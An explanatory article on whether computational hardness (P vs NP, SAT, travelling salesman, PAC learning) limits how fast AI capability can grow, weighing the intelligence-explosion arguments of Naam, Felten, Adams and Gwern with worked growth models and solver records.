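# Does the computational hardness of learning and search limit how fast general AI capability can grow?

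## What computational hardness is and what is said to be growing

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time, memory and other resources needed to solve a problem increase as the problem gets bigger. Since the 1970s, researchers have found thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in every case. Some of them closely resemble the work of an intelligent system, such as planning a route, finding a proof, or finding a rule that fits a body of data. If such work is hard for every machine, it is hard for AI systems too, and the question is whether that limits how fast their general capability can grow.

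The answer matters for AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. Some of these forecasts include an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones (recursive self-improvement) and growth speeds up sharply. But if designing a better AI is hard in the complexity theorist's sense, each round of improvement might need so much more computation than the last that growth slows down instead. The writer Ramez Naam has argued roughly this, and the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him at length and rejects the argument.

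### Problems, instances and cost

Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) defines computational problems as those that an algorithm, meaning an exact step-by-step procedure, could in principle solve. A problem is a family of questions. For example, "multiply two whole numbers" is a problem, and "what is 89 × 97?" is one instance of it. The input size, usually written $n$, is the length of the written instance, which for multiplication means the number of digits. Complexity theorists care about how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with $n$, and care little about any single instance.

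Grade-school multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps. Factoring a number, such as recovering the primes 89 and 97 from 8,633, takes far more steps with known methods. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, puts the fastest known method for ordinary computers at roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, compared with about $2^n$ for trying every possible divisor. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, the usual formal proxy for efficiency, if its running time stays below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It runs in exponential time if its running time grows like $2^n$.

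Suppose a computer can solve instances up to size $n = 50$ in a day, and the available computation then increases a thousandfold. If the number of steps is proportional to $n$, the largest solvable size also increases a thousandfold. If it is proportional to $n^2$, the new size satisfies $n^2 = 1{,}000 \times 50^2$, so the size increases by a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 32. If it is proportional to $2^n$, the new size satisfies $2^n = 1{,}000 \times 2^{50}$. Since 1,000 is about $2^{10}$, the size increases only from 50 to about 60.

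| Cost of size $n$ | Solvable size at first | With 1,000 times the computation | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 50 | about 1,580 | 50,000 |
| $n^3$ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| $2^n$ | 50 | about 60 | about 70 |

If available computation grows by the same factor every year, and the computation needed is polynomial in problem size, the largest solvable size also grows by a constant factor each year, though a smaller one. If the computation needed is $2^n$, the largest solvable size grows by a constant amount each year. Most of the intuition that hardness must slow AI down comes from this exponential case, so whether it does depends a good deal on whether the tasks that matter are exponential.

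The definitions apply in the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, and they ignore constant factors. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster than one taking $n^{10000}$ steps on any input that people care about, although the polynomial one counts as efficient. Such algorithms rarely turn up. Polynomial time has matched "fast in practice" often enough that complexity theorists became comfortable equating the two, and Aaronson lists the reason for the match among the field's open questions.

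### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP because a completed grid is quick to check, even though filling one in may take a very long time.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", and the task is to decide whether any assignment makes the formula true. This one is true when a and c are both true, whatever b is. In 3-SAT, each bracket holds three terms. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) uses the example of 100 variables, which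 have about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ possible assignments. Checking any one assignment takes a single pass through the formula.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, because each of those problems can be translated into it in polynomial time. SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. An example closer to research is deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols in a given formal system. Checking a proposed proof line by line is easy, but trying every possible proof takes about $2^n$ attempts.

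Whether P equals NP is the field's central open question. If they are equal, every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Almost every complexity theorist assumes the two are not equal.

### Worst case, average case and one-way functions

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the number of steps needed on the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case, measured over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, can take far fewer steps. Quicksort, a common sorting method, needs about $n^2$ steps on unlucky orderings, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that it still usually beats merge sort, which has a better worst case. The gap is wider for SAT. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, says in an interview reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve SAT "all the time in practice", for example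 to verify designs, although nobody knows a method for general formulas that is significantly faster than $2^n$ in the worst case.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard task correctly. This doesn't establish how common the hard instances are or whether they occur in practice. Average-case theory is meant to address these questions, but it requires a probability distribution over inputs, and Aaronson concedes that "the types of instances that normally arise in practice" are difficult to pin down.

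A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large random primes. A laptop can multiply them instantly, but no known method on ordinary computers recovers the primes in reasonable time. Cryptographers like this function because anyone can use it to generate hard instances. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) describes how encryption for financial transactions and state secrets relies on this asymmetry. One-way functions are more useful than NP-hardness for showing that a task is hard on typical inputs, because that hardness is part of their definition.

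### Learning as a computational problem

In learning theory, a learner is an algorithm that receives correctly labelled examples and has to label new ones. Aaronson gives the example of a bank that knows the credit histories of past borrowers and which of them defaulted, and wants to predict who will default next. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from. A very small class might contain every rule of the form "predict default if debts exceed x per cent of income".

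Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", in 1984. A PAC learner succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a rule with small error on new examples from the same source as its training examples. "Probably" allows for an unlucky training sample, and "approximately" allows for the errors that remain. The guarantee doesn't cover examples from a different source. Aaronson compares PAC learning to cramming from last year's exam, and he doesn't think it captures a physicist's predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed.

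Learning requires both examples and computation, and the two requirements can differ greatly. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the hypothesis class, so a modest sample may be enough even for an enormous class. But the learner must also search the class for a rule that fits the sample, and that search can be intractable. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that a polynomial-time method for learning certain simple grammars from labelled sentences would also break RSA, a widely used encryption system. In such a case the learner may have all the data it needs but no feasible way to find a rule that fits it.

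### Arrival, rate and ceiling

Capability growth means the rise over time in what the best AI systems can do, on a stated measure. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Another is the score on a fixed set of test questions. Neither is the same as $n$, the size of a problem instance. A system could go from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks by making fewer mistakes, without solving larger instances of any formal problem. Complexity theory provides no way to convert ten more variables in a formula into hours of skilled work, and anyone who argues from hardness to slow growth has to supply one.

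It also matters which aspect of growth hardness is supposed to limit. Hardness might delay the first human-level system. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a version of this idea, in which an efficient program that converses as well as a person may exist but take exponential resources to find. It would then be possible to imitate a brain on a computer, but programmers might never write the program that does it.

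Hardness might instead limit how fast systems improve by lowering the returns to research, meaning how much AI improves for a given proportional increase in research effort. Naam's argument is mainly about this. Whether the difficulty of improvement follows the $n^2$ row of the table or the $2^n$ row makes an enormous difference, and we can't tell which row applies just from the fact that some problems in AI are NP-hard.

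Hardness might instead limit what any system can ever do. If one-way functions exist, no AI running on ordinary computers will have a polynomial-time method for inverting them on typical inputs, however advanced it becomes. Aaronson stresses that all experience suggests the problems complexity theorists call intractable are at least as hard for humans as for computers.

An argument for one of these limits does not carry over to the others. The ceiling could be so far above human ability that it doesn't affect the rate of growth for a long time. A human-level system could take a century to find and then improve within months, or it could arrive early and improve slowly. A proof that perfect planning is NP-hard applies to the ceiling for perfect planning, and a forecast based on it would need several more premises.

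### Proved results and conjectures

Some hardness results are unconditional. Aaronson cites the 1981 proof by Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein that perfect play in chess, extended to an $n \times n$ board, takes time exponential in $n$. Other unconditional results apply to particular methods. The pigeonhole principle, that $n+1$ pigeons cannot fit into $n$ holes with at most one in each, is obvious to a person, but when it is written as a logical formula, large classes of SAT algorithms take exponentially many steps to solve it. This result covers only those algorithms, and a better algorithm could detect the pattern.

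A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows only that if the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then P = NP. The conclusion that no such algorithm exists depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Claims about encryption, and many of the strongest claims about learning, also assume that one-way functions or something close to them exist. The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds.

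One of the field's working assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), apparently failed in autumn 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of papers build on it. ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in the worst case in subexponential time, meaning time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-produced algorithm that would refute ETH, and Anthropic announced a refutation of its own. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer has checked OpenAI's argument in Lean, a language for formal proofs, with a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were organising an independent review, and experts had not yet reached a verdict in early November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof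 by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

The new algorithm is not polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. It seems to have almost no practical value for now. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version becomes faster than brute force only with more than $10^{10000}$ variables. The figure comes from a minor news site and deserves some caution, but it illustrates the gap between asymptotic running time and running time on any input that could physically exist.

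By contrast, a month later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a hardness conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Valiant formulated in 1979. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from an $n \times n$ table of numbers by the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by Anthropic's proof, the permanent needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but is much lower than the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method uses.

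Three independent proof checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though no full review by human mathematicians was on record. VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. An Oxford researcher quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) expects P versus NP to need new mathematics, while Aaronson has written that for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP feels as if it might not be far off. A proof that P = NP would not necessarily make hard problems easy, because the algorithm behind it could still be too slow to use, as Axios notes.

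## The case that hardness slows the growth of capability

People who argue that hardness slows the growth of capability are usually responding to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

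An intelligence explosion requires more than a machine that can design a better one. Each new machine must also design a better successor, and each round must bring enough improvement, soon enough, for the gains to build up. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who takes Good's thesis seriously, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra design ability comes from using design ability to build better minds. Those returns could be poor. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, and people who argue from hardness expect either that outcome or slow growth.

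### Naam's argument from chemistry

In early 2014 the science fiction novelist Ramez Naam published two guest posts on fellow novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Naam told Gizmodo, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, that he fully believes people could in principle create smarter-than-human machines. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AI systems design their successors in ever shorter rounds until a vastly superior mind appears almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, he calls this almost certainly wrong because "most real-world problems don't scale linearly".

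Naam's main example is computational chemistry. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s. Naam estimates that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then, yet the work is still hard. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation for all the electrons together. On a coarse grid with ten points along each of three dimensions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and $N$ electrons have $1{,}000^N$ joint positions. For the 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, that is $10^{84}$ joint positions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. According to Naam, the fastest are also the least accurate, and even they take about $N^2$ steps. An AI that relied on such approximations to design its successor would risk getting the design wrong.

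Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also an $N^2$ problem. In the original post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Naam's 70% comes from a calculation that assumes the human team is at level 1, designing a mind of level $I$ takes $I^p$ units of effort, and a designer of level $D$ supplies $D$ units. The designer can therefore build a mind of level $I = D^{1/p}$. A designer of level 2 can build a mind of level 2 if $p = 1$, about 1.41 if $p = 2$, and about 1.26 if $p = 3$. The 70% is the $p = 2$ case, since 1.41 divided by 2 is about 0.71.

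This arithmetic can't be right as it stands, because it implies that a team of level 1 can only build a mind of level 1, yet Naam starts with a team that has built a mind of level 2. An AI could also get an equally intelligent successor by copying its own files. Naam's updated post has more sensible numbers. The AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19%, and later gains keep shrinking, so that together they amount to one doubling.

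These numbers follow if we keep $p = 2$ but adjust the units of effort so that a level-1 team can build a level-2 mind. A designer of level $D$ can then build a mind of level $2D^{1/p}$. With $p = 2$, each round multiplies intelligence by the square root of the previous round's factor, so the AI improves by factors of 1.41, then 1.19, then 1.09. The product of all these factors is 2, so the AI rises from level 2 towards level 4 but never passes it. Naam's second post includes growth curves by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that start from the same assumption about what a level-1 designer can build. The table shows the results of this rule for several values of $p$.

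| Effort to design level $I$ grows as | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| $I^{1.1}$ | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| $I^2$ | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| $I^3$ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concludes that no takeoff occurs unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. But the process levels off at $2^{p/(p-1)}$ times the original team's ability, and this ceiling rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 1.1$, the ceiling is 2,048 times the original team's ability, which most people would call an explosion.

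### Fixed computation and starting from scratch

Every round in the table gets the same amount of computation and time. Naam partly acknowledges this, noting that Baumbart's curves leave out new hardware arriving over the years. Suppose instead that computation doubles each round, and that a designer's total effort is its level multiplied by its computation. With $p = 2$ the levels are then 2, 4, 8 and 16, exactly as in the linear row. With $p = 3$ growth settles at about 41% per round. So the ceiling comes from the fixed budget at least as much as from the hardness of the problem. This steady growth still isn't Good's explosion, because the supply of hardware determines its rate. If difficulty grows exponentially with $I$, doubling the computation every round adds only a roughly constant amount of intelligence each time.

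The ceiling also disappears if hardware stays fixed but the designer can take as long as it needs. With $p = 2$, going from level 2 to 4 takes two of the original rounds, from 4 to 8 takes four, and from 8 to 16 takes eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the level rises in proportion to time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects to the fixed budget on similar grounds.

Naam's model also assumes that each designer must do all the work of building its successor from scratch, which engineers rarely do. If a designer only has to do the extra work needed to get from the old level to the new one, then with $p = 2$ the levels become 2, 3.46, 5.09 and 6.80. The gain per round approaches 2, so growth again has no ceiling but doesn't explode.

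*Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff), considers an AI that improves itself incrementally. Each possible improvement has a size and a difficulty, and the AI first makes those with the highest ratio of size to difficulty. The post groups the improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If each tier is about twice as difficult as the one before, the doubling time stays constant, because the AI is also twice as capable when it gets there. If difficulty more than doubles from tier to tier, growth is slower than exponential. If the total work needed to reach a given quality grows as that quality to the power $p$, and designers do only the additional work needed to reach the next tier, each doubling takes $2^p$ times as much work as the previous one. The doubling time is then constant at $p = 1$, while at $p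 = 2$ the work rises fourfold per tier and growth is slower than exponential. If $p$ were below 1, growth would speed up.

Naam's conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. For $p = 2$ or more, self-improvement on fixed hardware gives linear growth or slower, whether or not designers start from scratch, but it doesn't stop at a small multiple of where it began. The value of $p$ is also a guess. *Why AI may not foom* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence.

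Naam also gives an example that doesn't depend on any exponent. He regards corporations as superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and, he guesses, millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next generation. Yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking, which is decent evidence that a feedback loop needn't produce runaway growth. But steady doubling is still exponential growth, which is much faster than the levelling-off in Baumbart's curves, and Intel could also keep hiring engineers and buying computers. Naam adds that the first smarter-than-human AI wouldn't come close to matching everyone who contributed to it, including the people behind its chips and the metallurgy they depend on. If so, his level-2 starting point favors the other side.

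In his reply, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), William Hertling compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from several factors that nobody knows precisely.

### Felten's argument from chess ratings

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related argument in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody would call that a wealth explosion. Computing power grew about 60% a year for decades, roughly a ten-billion-fold rise, but Felten thinks it changed human life gradually because each doubling brought only a little more of what people care about, such as health.

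Felten illustrates this pattern with chess. Players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of the time. He shows that the ratings of chess programs rose along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while both computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines works the same way, he argues, then a machine's performance as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence.

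As an equation, this is $dI/dt = \log I$, where $I$ is machine intelligence and $t$ is time. Felten says the solution grows like $T \log T$, where $T$ is the time elapsed. If $I = T \log T$, its slope is $\log T + 1$, while $\log I$ is $\log T + \log\log T$. Both are close to $\log T$ for large $T$, so the equation nearly holds. Between $T = 1{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, time increases a thousandfold and $I$ about two thousandfold. A quantity that doubled every 1,000 units of time would increase by a factor of more than $10^{300}$ over the same period.

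The philosopher Toby Ord classifies growth laws by assuming that the rate of growth is proportional to the current level raised to some power. A power of 0 gives linear growth, a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 reaches infinity in finite time. Felten's law, which is based on chess, falls just above 0 because its growth rate depends on the logarithm of the current level, and a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power. Naam's model, which is based on chemistry, has a power of exactly 0 when $p = 2$ and design is incremental. Felten's law therefore predicts nearly linear growth, and Naam's model predicts linear growth.

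However, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 additional points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, which is reasonable for chess, but it's unclear why the rate of AI progress should be proportional to something like an Elo rating rather than something like odds. Using odds could remove the logarithm from his equation.

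As someone who has studied complexity theory, Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, but he says nobody can know for sure, and he doesn't claim to have shown that growth will be slow. His firm conclusion is that Good wasn't entitled to "unquestionably", and that believers in an explosion have to explain why the feedback would be strong enough. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) makes a similar case in philosophy, arguing that the leading defences of the hypothesis depend on growth assumptions without enough support. This demand for support is the hardest part of the case to dispute, because it doesn't depend on a value for $p$ or a particular scale.

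### Hard tasks outside the laboratory

A contributor to a LessWrong thread, *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, supposes that each step up in intelligence is twice as difficult as the last but adds only a constant amount. The contributor expects progress to flatten out, perhaps well above the level of a human genius. Under these assumptions, progress would keep slowing but never stop completely. If the rate of work is proportional to the level of intelligence, the step from level 10 to 11 takes $2^{10}/10$, or about 100 units of time, and the step from 20 to 21 takes about 52,000.

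Another version of the argument, also from the forums, concerns the tasks that an already very capable AI would face. A fast takeoff seems to require one general method that works across many domains, since progress through many specialised methods would be slower. But many important problems are computationally hard in the general case. An AI that set out to run an economy much better than people do would have to assign huge numbers of jobs to workers and machines, and general task scheduling is NP-hard. If the best method takes about $2^n$ steps for $n$ jobs, a millionfold gain in hardware and software adds only about 20 jobs to the largest problem the AI can solve perfectly. An exponential jump in computing ability would then bring no comparable jump in economic or strategic power.

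The $2^n$ in this argument depends on something like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now in serious doubt. A bigger weakness is that the argument is about finding a perfect schedule, which a factory doesn't need. General-purpose solvers for satisfiability and related problems already handle many large practical cases. Forum advocates of the argument concede that this success weakens it, but don't say by how much.

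Some people on the forums use the hardness argument only against the idea that an AI could rapidly gain powers that look like magic, which they distinguish from beating humans at every task. In one popular scenario, for example, an AI predicts how proteins fold and uses them to build tiny machines. They say that if predicting the fold of an arbitrary protein is NP-hard, it's hard for any mind. But the AI could choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict.

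Another idea from a forum is that each environment has a single best AI design, and that this design is fairly simple. Self-improvement would then end once someone found it, and further gains would come only from more hardware. But growth up to that point could be very sudden. If human-built systems are far below the best design and a roughly human-level AI can find it, one step of improvement might close most of the gap.

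### Adams and hardness as a barrier

The most recent essay in this line, Keith Adams's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (April 2026), argues that the debate over superhuman AI rests on a word with no technical meaning. No theorem bounds "intelligence" and no test detects it. Hardness does have a technical meaning, and it applies to every possible method on any kind of computer that people know how to build. Adams recommends that anyone who wants to contain AI build the barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even without deliberate barriers, he expects AI systems to face many intractable problems, just as people do.

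The essay is openly polemical and appears on the site of Pebblebed, a venture capital firm. Adams wants readers to reject drastic measures against AI, including nationalising the industry and banning whole branches of research. An investor in technology companies has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

Adams's argument has gaps. His examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman, satisfiability and packing a bag with the most valuable items. These are hard in the worst case, whereas cryptography relies on problems that are hard in typical cases, so its success is weak evidence that ordinary obstacles will stop an AI. His argument also concerns the limit of AI ability, not how fast it grows. His point about vocabulary even counts against Naam, because if "intelligence" has no technical meaning, then neither does "designing intelligence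 of level $I$ takes $I^2$ steps".

### The premises behind these arguments

Naam and Felten both assume that the difficulty of AI design rises steeply with the AI's level. Chemists can count electrons and measure how the computation needed for a simulation grows with their number, but nobody has a comparable unit of intelligence, so the exponent for AI design comes from analogy. Small changes in that exponent greatly change the result, as the row for $p = 1.1$ shows. Both also assume that an AI's contribution to research grows no faster than its level, and Felten assumes it grows much more slowly. If small gains in ability make new kinds of work possible, that assumption is false over at least part of the range.

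Growth also stays slow only if other inputs, such as more hardware, running time or copies of the same AI, don't make up the difference. Naam leaves most of these out of his model, and Felten combines everything into one quantity, $I$.

The scheduling argument and Adams's essay depend on two other assumptions: that the AI must solve hard problems exactly, or nearly so, on instances close to the worst case, and that modest gains on those problems bring only modest advantages in the world. Complexity theory does not address the second assumption, because it measures the computing resources needed to find a solution, not how useful the solution is.

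## The case that hardness leaves room for fast growth

One of the most detailed replies to Naam comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern starts by filling in the steps that people who argue from hardness usually leave out. The result is roughly this chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small problem sizes.
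3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises hold, even the best AI has only small long-term effects, and a further step extends this from one AI to all AIs together. The conclusion depends on all five premises. Gwern accepts that it follows from them, but considers each one questionable or false.

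### Formulas with millions of variables

Gwern spends longest on the first premise. Someone with a real problem rarely needs the best answer for every possible input. They can accept a nearly optimal answer, or use a method that suits only the inputs they actually meet. They can also change the problem, as a warehouse owner does by painting lines on the floor for robots that navigate badly to follow. Gwern also lists randomised methods, but these probably help less, because most complexity theorists expect any problem with an efficient randomised method to have an efficient non-random one too.

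Satisfiability is the best-studied problem whose real inputs are often easier than the worst case. Most modern solvers guess values for some variables and work out what those guesses force. When a solver hits a contradiction, it finds which guesses caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) note in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that such programs routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from chip verification, software analysis and planning. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program solved a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses in 14.5 seconds. Trying every assignment would have taken about $2^{19{,}900{,}000}$ steps, but the program never had to undo a guess, so the formula was very easy despite its size.

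These industrial formulas aren't average ones either. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) points out that the same solvers need exponential time on random formulas. Industrial formulas must therefore come from a small, highly structured subset of all possible formulas, but nobody has been able to say exactly what that structure is.

One popular idea was community structure, in which the variables fall into clusters with few links between them, as they tend to in industrial formulas. But Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. They also found, using a random model that imitates industrial formulas, that the standard solvers almost always fail on some strongly clustered instances.

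Singh and colleagues suggest instead that a solver works through a formula in chunks and carries only a short summary from each chunk to the next. They prove that formulas that split up well this way have short proofs, and that formulas for checking a basic property of floating-point addition split up well. But their guarantee for solvers assumes that the solver makes the right choices, and they say that no theory yet both describes real formulas and guarantees quick proofs.

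So a task can be NP-hard and still be feasible. But nobody can tell from theory whether the instances of a new task, such as designing a better AI, will be easy. The record of solvers' successes is also somewhat selective, because engineers keep using solvers only where they work.

### Travelling-salesman tours

The travelling salesman problem allows a more precise check, because records of it go back seventy years. The University of Waterloo lists the largest nontrivial instances solved exactly, from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points in 2006. The fastest known method with a guaranteed running time for every instance takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, so each doubling of computation adds one city. Going from 49 to 85,900 that way would have taken more than 85,000 doublings, but processors that double in speed every 18 months double only about 35 times in 52 years.

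The rest of the gain came from better methods and from the structure of the instances. The main method lets the salesman travel fractions of a road. That makes the problem much easier to solve, and the length of the fractional solution is a lower bound on the length of any real tour. The program then adds rules that every real tour satisfies, which raises the bound. If the bound stops rising, the program picks a road, splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't, and continues with each group. Once the bound reaches the length of the best tour found so far, that tour is provably the shortest.

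| Stops | Best result | Processor time for the exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | exact, 2018 | about 250 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | exact, 2025 | about 44 years |
| 109,399 stars | exact | 128 days |
| 1,904,711 cities worldwide | at most 0.0471% too long | not solved exactly |
| 1,331,906,450 stars | at most 0.38% too long | not solved exactly |

The largest instance that the Waterloo researchers and their collaborators have solved exactly has 119,614 stars, but University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* notes that it splits into two separate problems. The 109,399-star instance in the table is therefore the fairer record. However, University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* notes that the 49,687-pub instance was much harder. According to the table, the pubs took about 700 times as much processor time with fewer than half as many stops, so the number of stops is evidently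 a poor guide to how hard an instance is.

The Korean tour shows that finding a good answer can take much less time than proving that an answer is the best. According to University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun reported a tour only 0.09% longer than the shortest possible within an hour of receiving the data. He found the shortest tour the next day, but proving that nothing shorter exists took until March. The researchers wonder whether their improved method worked so well on this instance only by luck.

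University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports that the best known tour of the 1.9 million cities shrank by about 1,530 kilometres, or 0.02%, between September 2003 and October 2025. The 2003 tour was already within 0.07% of the shortest possible length, so there was little room to improve it. For 1.33 billion stars, University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* reports a tour at most 0.38% longer than the shortest one.

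### AlphaFold and the folding problem

In his second post, Naam said that "some important scenarios of protein folding" are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, at least in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test, predicting structures that the organisers knew but the entrants didn't. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, far above every other entrant's. DeepMind later released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins.

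AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without searching for the one with the lowest energy. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out. Given a new protein, the program looks up related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together across these relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one position requires a compensating change at the other. A neural network combines many such clues with the patterns it has learned from known structures, and outputs the position of each atom.

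Natural proteins are also a very unusual sample of all possible chains. Cells can't get around NP-hardness, and an organism would die if its proteins took exponentially long to fold, so natural selection has favored chains that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold predicts shapes for these chains, and it does noticeably worse on proteins with few known relatives. Its success doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, which is about arbitrary chains.

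This is the best example for Gwern's side, because people had cited the hardness of the general problem as a reason to expect slow progress. However, the shortcut depended on known structures that had taken about fifty years of laboratory work to determine. An AI can't count on finding comparable data for every hard problem.

### Where an approximate answer is no easier

Settling for a nearly perfect answer doesn't always help, as the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in 1997 for MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible when each clause contains three different variables. A clause fails only if all three of its terms are false. If we set every variable by flipping a coin, that happens with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$, so random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

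Håstad showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above the 7/8 that coin flips satisfy on average. This worst-case limit holds even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause. He proved it by translating ordinary satisfiability problems into formulas of two kinds. If the original problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies every clause of the new formula. If it has none, no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of them. A polynomial-time method that always satisfied, say, 88% of the clauses in the first kind of formula would tell the two kinds apart, and so could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

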